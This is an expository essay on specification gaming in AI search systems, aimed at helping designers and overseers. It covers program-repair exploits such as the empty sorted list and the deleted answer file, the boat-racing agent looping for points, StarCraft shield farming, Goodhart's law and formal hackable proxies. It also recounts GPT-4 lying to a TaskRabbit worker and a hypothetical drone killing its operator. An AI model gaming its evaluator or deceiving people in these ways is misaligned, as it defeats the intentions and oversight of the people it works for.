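# Unexpected solutions from AI systems optimising in narrow domains, and what they mean for oversight

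## Objectives, search and evaluators

Many AI systems work by search. They generate candidate answers to a problem, score each one, and use the scores to decide what to try next. On a narrow problem, such as a board game, a circuit or a question in combinatorics, these systems can try far more candidates than a person could, and they often return answers their designers did not foresee. Some of these answers are discoveries, which do what the designers wanted and which experts accept after examining them. Others are exploits, which score well without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking.

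Researchers have known about both for decades, mostly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases from people who breed programs and simulated creatures by artificial evolution, some from the 1990s. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from machine learning more widely. The systems are engineered very differently, but most run some version of the same loop.

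### The loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of search. The goal is a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible but no triangles or closed circuits of four lines. A network's score is its number of lines minus a penalty for every triangle or four-line circuit. One method, called hill-climbing, starts with a random network, adds or removes one line, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It repeats this until no single change raises the score.

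A system's search space is the set of all candidates it could return. In this example, it contains every network on 50 points. There are 2^1225 of these, because each of the 1,225 pairs of points either has a line or lacks one. The objective is the numerical score that the designers built the system to raise, also called the reward or the fitness, depending on the method. The evaluator is whatever gives a candidate its score. A few lines of code are enough here, but an evaluator can also be a simulator, a measuring instrument, another AI model or a person.

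Hill-climbing can get stuck on a network that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist elsewhere in the search space. More elaborate methods differ mainly in how they propose candidates and escape these dead ends. None of these methods requires an explanation of why a candidate scores well, so they keep a change that raises the score whether the rise comes from a real improvement or a mistake in the evaluator.

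### Three families of method

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. As Lehman and colleagues describe it, a program copies candidates, makes random changes to the copies, and lets the higher-scoring ones leave more offspring. Many versions also combine parts of two parents. To breed a walking robot, an engineer might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, then breed from the controllers that got furthest. Because the changes are random, the search gets its direction only from selection, which depends on the score.

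Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent through trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, and receives a number, the reward, as it acts. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward over the long run. In self-play, a variant common in game programs, the system plays against itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does, and the rules of the game supply the score. David Silver of DeepMind describes this as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. Over 40 days of training, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero arrived at the corner openings that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for its own. (Its predecessor,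 AlphaGo, had already startled professionals with what became known as Move 37.)

In the third family, a large language model writes candidate programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which starts from an "evaluate" function that the user writes. The system picks two stored programs, favouring high scorers, puts them in a prompt in order of score, and has the model write the next version. An evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. A run draws on the order of a million samples from the model, which is small compared with the search spaces. In one FunSearch problem, the goal is to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three values to each coordinate, such that no three points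 are in a line. The researchers put the number of possibilities at around 3^1600, which has more than 760 digits.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used it to evolve search programs, each of which had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could. One slow call to the language model could then lead to millions of quick trials.

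The boundaries between the families are blurring. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the language model unchanged, but *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that another system, TTT-Discover, adapts the model's weights to the problem at hand, which brings it close to reinforcement learning. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent also runs the search. It decides which past attempts to build on and can replace the usual selection rules with its own, so a stronger model improves both the candidates and the search.

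### Objective, proxy and intention

The intention is what the designers wanted, including whatever they never wrote down. In some problems the objective captures it almost perfectly. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) uses the puzzle of fitting equal circles into a unit square so that they are as large as possible. A candidate is a list of centres, and its score is the smaller of two numbers: the least distance from any centre to a wall, and half the least distance between any two centres. Two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) score 0.25, limited by their distance from the walls. Moving both centres towards the middle until the two numbers are equal raises the score to about 0.293. A larger score always means a better packing, which is all the mathematician wants.

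Elsewhere designers need a proxy, a measurable objective used in place of the intention. The distance a robot covers before it falls is a proxy for walking well. Designers use proxies when they can't measure the intention, or when they can but the measurement doesn't show the search whether it is making progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematician who asked the AlphaEvolve team for partial scores on a problem about hyperplanes (flat slices through a space), so that 5.1 would mean "six hyperplanes, but nearly five". Whole numbers alone didn't show whether the search was getting closer. The mathematician also saw the danger, remarking that in this problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team proposed a heavy penalty for every edge the hyperplanes missed. Such additions often work, but they change what the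 system is optimising. One boat-racing agent, for example, ended up going in circles to collect bonus points.

The objective is only one part of what designers specify. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. It makes sense to include the permitted actions and the stopping rules too, since they also define the task for the system. Bérczi, whose experiments ran on AlphaEvolve, strictly separates the code that the search may rewrite from the harness, the fixed code that runs and scores it. "Changing the harness changes the meaning of the experiment," whereas rewriting the other code gives a new search strategy.

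A narrow domain, finally, is a single well-delimited task: one game, one circuit, one mathematical construction, or one faulty program to repair.

### The sorting program that returned nothing

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) described a way of repairing faulty software by evolution, later known as GenProg. It takes a program with a bug, some tests the program passes, and at least one it fails. GenProg builds a population of variants and throws out any that do not compile or that fail every test. It scores the rest by a weighted sum of the tests they pass, picks parents with better odds for higher scorers, and recombines them. It then mutates the results by deleting a statement, swapping it for another, or inserting one from elsewhere in the same program. The search stops at the first variant that passes every test, and a clean-up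 step removes changes the repair does not need. In the original experiments, GenProg repaired ten C programs, totalling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average.

GenProg's designers knew that a test is only a proxy for a correct program. Their example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer but then runs forever. A variant that just prints the second number and exits passes the test for that input, but given 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. GenProg therefore also needs tests for the behaviour that the repair must preserve.

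Deciding how many such tests to use, and which ones, turned out to be the hard part. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) reports that the tests checked that the output was in sorted order, and that GenProg's repaired program always returned an empty list.

A program meant to sort [3,1,2] can pass a check for order by returning an empty list. The check fails an output only if a number is larger than the one after it, and an empty list has no pairs to compare. Requiring the output to be the same length as the input rules out the empty list but still allows [0,0,0]. Requiring the same elements as well leaves only the right answer, [1,2,3].

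| Output for [3,1,2] | In order | Same length | Same elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,2] | no | yes | yes |
| [ ] | yes | no | no |
| [0,0,0] | yes | yes | no |
| [1,2,3] | yes | yes | yes |

Even a sorting task needs a carefully worded objective. The output must contain the same elements as the input, in order, and "same elements" has to count repeats, or [1,2,2] would pass as a sorted version of [2,1,1]. The tests also need enough varied inputs. If [3,1,2] were the only one, a program that always printed [1,2,3] would pass. When both conditions are met, the tests match the intention, because the whole intention can be stated in one sentence.

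Few real tasks can be written out like that. One of GenProg's first cases was a small web server with a security hole in the code that handles data sent by visitors (POST requests). Weimer's team had five tests, and GenProg removed the POST feature. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair, but nobody could list in advance everything that a web server's users rely on. In a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that tests are by nature partial, and that some program will always satisfy a partial specification while missing the full, unwritten one. Tests are still the standard way to judge automatic repairs, including those that language models write.

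Two more of GenProg's exploits did not depend on the content of the tests. In one project, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output stored in a text file. One variant deleted the file and output nothing, and the comparison counted as a perfect match. Lehman and colleagues add that the deletion also gave perfect scores to the rest of the population, though those programs were plainly broken too. In another project, the researchers capped processor time to stop runaway programs, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. In both projects, the search space contained programs that no one had thought of as candidates.

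Weimer advises anyone who writes tests for such a system to ask whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass. This check takes little effort and would have caught the sorting case.

*Astor* (2018), a paper on a later program repair framework, cites one study in which the vast majority of patches from GenProg and two similar tools removed the bug by deleting functionality, and another in which patches failed to generalise beyond their tests. Le Goues and colleagues accept that repair quality is a problem but doubt that deletion is always a bad repair. In their own trial on a web server, a patch closed a security hole but also disabled one rare kind of text replacement. When they replayed 12,000 historical requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tests cannot determine whether such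 a patch counts as an exploit, because that depends on what the server's owner wanted.

Systems built on language models propose far better candidates than GenProg's random edits, but they depend on the evaluator just as much. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists the manual design of an "unhackable" evaluator as the first step in using AlphaEvolve. In practice, people achieve this by trial and error, if at all. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the user's evaluation function, but it controls what it submits for scoring. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, and one of them found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". A same-length check like the one in the table would not catch this. Georgiev and colleagues encountered a subtler problem. Where a condition such as positivity had to hold everywhere,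 the evaluator tested it only at separate points, and the system exploited the gaps between them.

Such an exploit can also spread during a search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in an evolutionary search, a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so that its descendants fill the population and the rest of the run is wasted. *AgentDiscover* reports finding and correcting loopholes in evaluators that earlier research had used. Bérczi plans about ten shorter runs per problem instead of one long one, partly to leave time between runs to close loopholes.

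## When a solution counts as unexpected

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from one's expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. By this definition, whether a solution is unexpected depends on the observer, so two people can disagree about the same result.

Carole Knibbe, then a doctoral student, helped build a computer model of genome evolution. Its only clear result was that genome size varied with the mutation rate, in both the coding and non-coding parts. Knibbe thought this was trivial, but the bioinformatician Laurent Duret called it a scoop, because theory had predicted the link only for the coding part. A result can also surprise a researcher even though it uses a known technique. The physicist Mario Krenn's search program returned an experiment that Krenn had thought impossible, and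 it turned out to use a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had never come across.

Whose expectation counts depends on the question. Designers' expectations matter most for oversight, because designers can only write rules against solutions they can imagine. Deciding whether a solution is new to a field requires asking the field's experts. The two groups can react very differently. Marc Schoenauer's team used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and the high scores delighted them. An expert who looked at the layouts said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept them.

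Surprise also comes in degrees. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) points to a formal measure, Bayesian surprise, which compares a person's beliefs before and after an observation. Using it requires knowing the person's starting beliefs, and researchers rarely write theirs down as probabilities. A rougher scale is easier to apply, running from moves that nobody predicted in detail, through strategies that experts didn't already use, to results that people thought impossible.

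### From unpredicted moves to new strategies

Any strong game-playing program makes moves that nobody predicted. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which move it would play each turn. An unpredicted move is the weakest kind of surprise, and it may mean only that nobody had analysed the position as deeply as the program.

AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit, which presses diagonally on an opponent's stone. Go players learn from a young age to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that the person narrating the match in DeepMind's London office stopped talking for a moment, and that people there spent the next hour or two trying to work out the plan behind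 the move.

A solution can also be unexpected because experts knew of the strategy but had rejected it. Libratus, a program that beat leading poker professionals in 2017, made bets far larger than the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, says that with 100 dollars in the pot, people would bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or 150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around 10,000. Good players had seen such bets mostly from bad players, so they had dismissed the strategy. They were surprised that these "overbets" worked when made in the right spots with the right mix of strong and weak hands.

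Sometimes experts avoid a strategy because they care about something the score leaves out. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk, played Germany with fleets, although Germany is traditionally an army power. This opening is a gamble that France won't attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, has copied some of the program's ideas but still won't play the full opening. Zijlstra suspects it would improve an experienced player's average result, but hates the thought of throwing away a game that was otherwise going well.

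### Walking without feet

Results that people thought impossible are the most striking, and two simulated robots show what "impossible" tends to mean.

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. They first used evolution in a simulator to collect a wide range of gaits. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, fills a grid. Each cell stands for one combination of how much of the time each of the six feet touches the ground, and the algorithm keeps the fastest gait it finds for each cell. In one cell, all six feet had to stay off the ground the whole time. The team assumed this cell would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. (The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.)

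Sumeet Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues about a similar experience with a simulated humanoid. In this standard benchmark, a roughly human-shaped figure has to move forward as fast as possible. The simulator normally ends a trial when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra's team removed this rule to see what would happen. Their method also searched for varied gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and they had assumed that a gait with no contact from either foot made no sense. The figure immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and almost never touching the ground with either foot.

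In both cases, people had assumed that walking means staying upright, and that staying upright means putting feet on the ground. They mistook these assumptions for limits on what a body can do. The six-legged robot's task never required it to stay upright, and the humanoid's task no longer did once the team removed the height rule. The six-legged robot's case was already in print when Batra's team did its work, and anyone who had it in mind would have been less surprised by the humanoid.

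The two collections classify these gaits differently. Lehman and colleagues list elbow-walking among legitimate solutions that went beyond expectations, while Dharna and colleagues put hip-gliding in a chapter on reward hacking and call it an exploit. The label a result deserves does not depend on how surprising it is.

An apparently impossible result is a good reason to check the evaluator. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design the controls that brake an aircraft landing on a carrier. It produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, which seemed suspicious for such a hard problem. The controls were producing forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Babak Hodjat was equally suspicious of an evolved program that seemed to have too few rules to pass on the correct one of several input signals. Hodjat's team tested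 it on every possible case, expecting to find a bug, but it passed them all. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

### Why people can't predict a stronger player

There is also a general argument that people should expect surprises, at least from systems that outperform them. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) made an early, related argument about speed and learning. It disputed the common belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. Wiener's main evidence was a set of checkers programs that adjusted their strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, often with tactics that no one had foreseen.

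Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might understand it only after the machine had finished its task, when it was too late to intervene. This worry applies to any machine that works faster than people can follow, even one no cleverer than they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, later developed an argument that does not depend on speed. It is called Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a mind greater than a human one, and the editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* applies the idea to Deep Blue. Step by step, the argument is:

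1. Suppose a person could predict exactly what Deep Blue would play in any position.
2. The person could then play that move in the same position.
3. Anyone who always plays Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue plays better than this person.
5. So the person can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

The argument is sound for chess, but each premise has limits. The first premise has to mean prediction "without machine aid", a qualifier that appears in *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a former website that explained ideas in AI alignment. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue and enough time can predict its moves by running it. The person also has to be right in every position that matters. Many moves are easy to foresee, such as recapturing a piece, but someone who predicts nine moves out of ten can still lose because of the tenth.

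The third premise works because playing chess well consists entirely of choosing good moves. Yampolskiy extends the argument to superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, with a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. This extension is less secure, because someone who can predict a system's decisions in one setting has matched its ability only in that setting, which may be a small part of what it can do.

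The fourth premise often fails in narrow domains. GenProg, the program that "repaired" a sorting routine by making it return nothing, was not better than its designers at fixing software. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* covers such cases by defining a system as cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the strategies it might use. This can happen because the system is more intelligent than they are, or because it searches a part of the search space that people handle badly, even though it is less capable overall. Arbital suggests that most stories about surprising algorithms can be seen as the second kind. Both footless walkers fit this description, since their algorithms tried postures that the researchers had not considered. They also count against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the system and the person predicting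 it.

The argument also has a modest conclusion, that stronger players will make some unpredicted moves. A prediction fails even when the program plays the move that the person ranked second, so the argument gives no reason to expect anything like Move 37, let alone a result that people thought impossible.

For a solution to count as unexpected, the system needs to find something that people don't know. An entry on LessWrong describes "strong" uncontainability, where people would not recognise a solution as good even if they saw it in advance. Someone from the tenth century, asked how to cool a house, might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. If they were shown the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

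How often an AI system could find an unexpected solution today depends on how much people already know about the domain. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, so it may allow many unexpected solutions. Chemistry is much better understood, and even an extremely intelligent system should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no system can find a better strategy for it.

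### Predicting the result without the moves

The usual reply to the unpredictability argument is that people can often predict the outcome a strong system will reach without knowing the steps it will take. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they knew it would choose moves that led to wins.

LessWrong makes this precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an onlooker gives every legal move a probability. If there are 20 legal moves and the onlooker has no idea which one Deep Blue will play, each gets 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The onlooker's forecasts for the two players are therefore identical on any single turn, but the onlooker expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue plays a move that seemed unlikely, the onlooker should suspect that its search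 found something they missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This reply is correct for chess, but it depends on the onlooker knowing the objective and the system being good enough to achieve it. Most importantly, the objective has to cover what the onlooker cares about, as it does in chess, where winning is the whole point.

Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons in a war. No one could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

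GenProg and the boat-racing agent that circled for bonus points are small-scale examples of the same thing. Anyone could have predicted that the repaired sorting program would pass its tests and that the boat would score highly. The program did pass, and the boat averaged 20% more than human players without needing to finish the course. But these correct predictions were about scores, and would have applied to sorting or racing only if the objectives had matched the designers' intentions.

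Some safety guarantees don't require anyone to predict particular moves. A chess program that can only choose from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, however strong it gets. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability rules out 100% safe AI therefore doesn't follow from the proof. Yampolskiy does accept that people can make some predictions about the systems they design, and that these can make AI safer.

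### Programs that people have to run

Computer science provides a separate reason for surprise, which is easy to confuse with Vinge's. Rice's theorem states that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a certain output. Stephen Wolfram argues that some programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Lehman and colleagues use a limit of this kind to explain how algorithms can surprise the researchers who wrote them.

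Neither idea has anything to do with intelligence. Even very simple programs can be irreducible, including cellular automata, which update the cells of a grid according to a fixed rule and need not have a goal. Getting better at chess helps a person predict Deep Blue's moves, but no amount of skill lets them predict what an irreducible program will do without working through its steps.

These limits still allow a good deal of prediction. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but people can prove things about particular ones. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described in less detail.

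Researchers often can't tell what a search will return by reading its code, so they have to run it and look at the results. The score alone is not enough. Peter Krcah, who was breeding simulated creatures to jump, saw scores improve nearly tenfold, but found only by watching the creatures that they weren't jumping. They were tall poles that toppled and swung their feet into the air. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly.

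### What the collections of cases can show

Much of the evidence about unexpected solutions comes from collections of anecdotes, so it matters how people compiled them. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers behind each chosen story became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

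Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind took a different approach in 2018. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she merged several existing lists into a master list and invited readers to submit more examples. She aimed to cover clear exploits comprehensively, leaving out legitimate discoveries and solutions that were merely poor.

Dharna and colleagues, writing in August 2026, combined both approaches. They posted a call for anecdotes on social media and in their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who had told them suitable stories, for example over drinks at a conference. They count 16 of their 26 anecdotes as new and took the other ten from public sources such as interviews, blog posts and papers. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten people, because they wanted behaviour that had surprised researchers who were studying something else.

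These collections are good evidence that unexpected solutions exist and vary widely. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Evolution found one of the footless walkers and reinforcement learning found the other, so such behaviour is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm.

The collections can't show how common unexpected solutions are. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many experiments went as expected, and nobody sends in stories about those. The 32 out of 90 reflects the editors' choices, not how often evolution surprises people. Dharna and colleagues asked especially for behaviour that could seem unsafe, and sent out an example as a guide to how surprising a story should be. The collections also aren't independent of each other, because Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both sets of anecdotes and Krakovna co-authored the second. A collection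 like this can't support Dharna and colleagues' claim that their cases demonstrate that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI".

They could still be right, because there is also a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually treat a surprising solution as a bug, fix it and publish only the final experiment, so many cases have probably gone unreported. They suggest surveying researchers about how often results surprise them. A survey would at least include people with nothing striking to report, although it would depend on respondents' memory and judgement.

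Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome, so a reader who has just learned that a robot walked on its elbows may feel that the researchers should have seen it coming. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to make allowances for this, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That seems fair, though years of retelling could also exaggerate the surprise. The best evidence that a result was unexpected is an expectation formed before the run. Krenn, for example, had worked out an upper limit of nine dimensions before the program returned a result with ten.

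### Stories that never happened

Some of the best-known stories in this field are not based on any documented experiment. In one, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The network learns to recognise the weather instead, so it does very well in tests and then fails in use. The writer Gwern Branwen looked into the story's origins and found many conflicting versions but no documented experiment that matched them. Branwen also gathered better-documented examples to use instead, many of which went into Krakovna's list.

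Lehman and colleagues describe a real case that makes much the same point as the tank story. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored nearly all their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by eating one item and refusing the next. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

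In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator, who kept refusing it permission to strike. News outlets reported this as a real simulation, but the Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton explained that it was a thought experiment. The story isn't evidence that any system has behaved this way, though it may be a reasonable illustration of what a badly chosen objective could lead to.

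Other stories are true but lose important details as they spread. In 2023, media reports described how GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to get the person to help. Dharna and colleagues compared this with the technical report from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The center's researchers had suggested hiring a worker and had supplied an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher clicked the links, typed the messages and nudged the model when it got stuck. But when the worker asked whether they were talking to a robot, GPT-4 itself came up with the answer that it had a vision impairment.

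## The gap between the written objective and the intention

A score can omit part of the intention for years without anyone noticing, because people who do well on one part of a task usually do well on the rest. A person with a high score in a racing game, for example, has normally finished the race. A search algorithm, however, selects candidate solutions only by their score, so it does not penalise those that neglect what the score omits. These candidates often score highest, because a high score is easier to reach without meeting the omitted requirement.

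### What four scores omitted

The boat-racing agent that went in circles was playing CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race round a course. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for making progress round it. OpenAI's researchers used the in-game score as the reward, which was standard practice, and assumed that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. In their account, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally.

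The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, had a similar flaw. A team of agents, each controlling one unit, fights an enemy army, and the designers rewarded any damage to an enemy's health or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to destroy Protoss units, let their shields recover, and then damaged them again. The damage was meant to eliminate the enemy, but the score left that purpose out. Suppose a unit has 50 points of health and 50 of shield. Destroying it outright earns 100 points, but agents that let the shield regrow earn another 50 each time they strip it again.

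Both scores rewarded steps towards a goal, which is called reward shaping. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest form, the designer assigns each situation a value, and the extra reward is the change in value from one situation to the next. If the boat gained points for moving forward along the course and lost the same number for moving back, a full circle would add nothing to its score. Deducting points when shields regrow would likewise remove the benefit of waiting.

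The other two scores measured a result that the system could get in an easier way than the designers intended. In a Lego-stacking task, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Lifting and placing a block is difficult, so the agent flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. The score omitted the block's orientation and its position over the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding both conditions, but warn that designers can easily miss one.

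In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks. To get them to walk, he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims wanted creatures that pushed themselves along, but the score measured only speed, so a tall creature could do well by falling, which turned the energy stored in its height into motion. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its speed.

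Peter Krcah had trouble with two scores in a row when breeding creatures for jumping. The first was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then switched to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. This ruled out motionless towers but led to the toppling poles described earlier, which swung that block into the air as the other end fell. Neither score required the whole body to be off the ground at once. Measuring the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment would have come closer to what people mean by jumping.

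### Four forms of Goodhart's law

All four cases are examples of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates some of them with a score for written answers that tends to favour long ones.

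In regressional Goodhart, the score is true quality plus random error, so choosing the top scorer means choosing partly for quality and partly for luck. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. A candidate that scores 4 points above average will then, on average, be 2 points above average in quality. Choosing higher scorers still helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest.

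Errors in a measure do much more harm when a few of them are huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, and the measure becomes negatively correlated with the goal among the top scores. Loopholes in an evaluator can produce such errors. Most of GenProg's broken programs got low scores, but the one that deleted the file of correct answers got a perfect score.

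In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the range where score and quality were correlated. Longer answers may be better among answers of ordinary length, but not when they run to fifty pages. In causal Goodhart, score and quality are correlated only because they share a cause. Well-informed writers may write longer answers, but padding an answer doesn't make the writer better informed. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this form as adversaries trying to game the proxy. Gao and his co-authors did not expect to see it in their experiments because they thought their models were too weak.

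*Embedded Agency* considers regressional Goodhart the easiest to correct for, since a designer who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. CoastRunners fits the extremal form best. The link between points and finishing came from the way people play the game, and nobody had checked whether it held for boats that never leave a lagoon.

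### When a proxy is hackable

Goodhart's law is a general warning and can't tell a designer whether a particular proxy is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal test. It compares a proxy with the true reward, which stands for the designers' intention, over a set of policies. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect. The proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

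J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If there is no such change, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. The table compares two proxy rewards, one that counts only the attic and one that counts the attic and the bedroom.

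| Policy | True reward | Attic proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A proxy that rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because no switch from one fixed choice of rooms to another raises it and lowers the true reward.

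This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Suppose that each day it has a three-in-four chance of cleaning only the attic, and otherwise cleans the whole house. It then averages 1.25 on the attic-and-bedroom proxy and 1.5 in true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day scores 1 on the proxy and 2 in true reward. Switching from that policy to the random one therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

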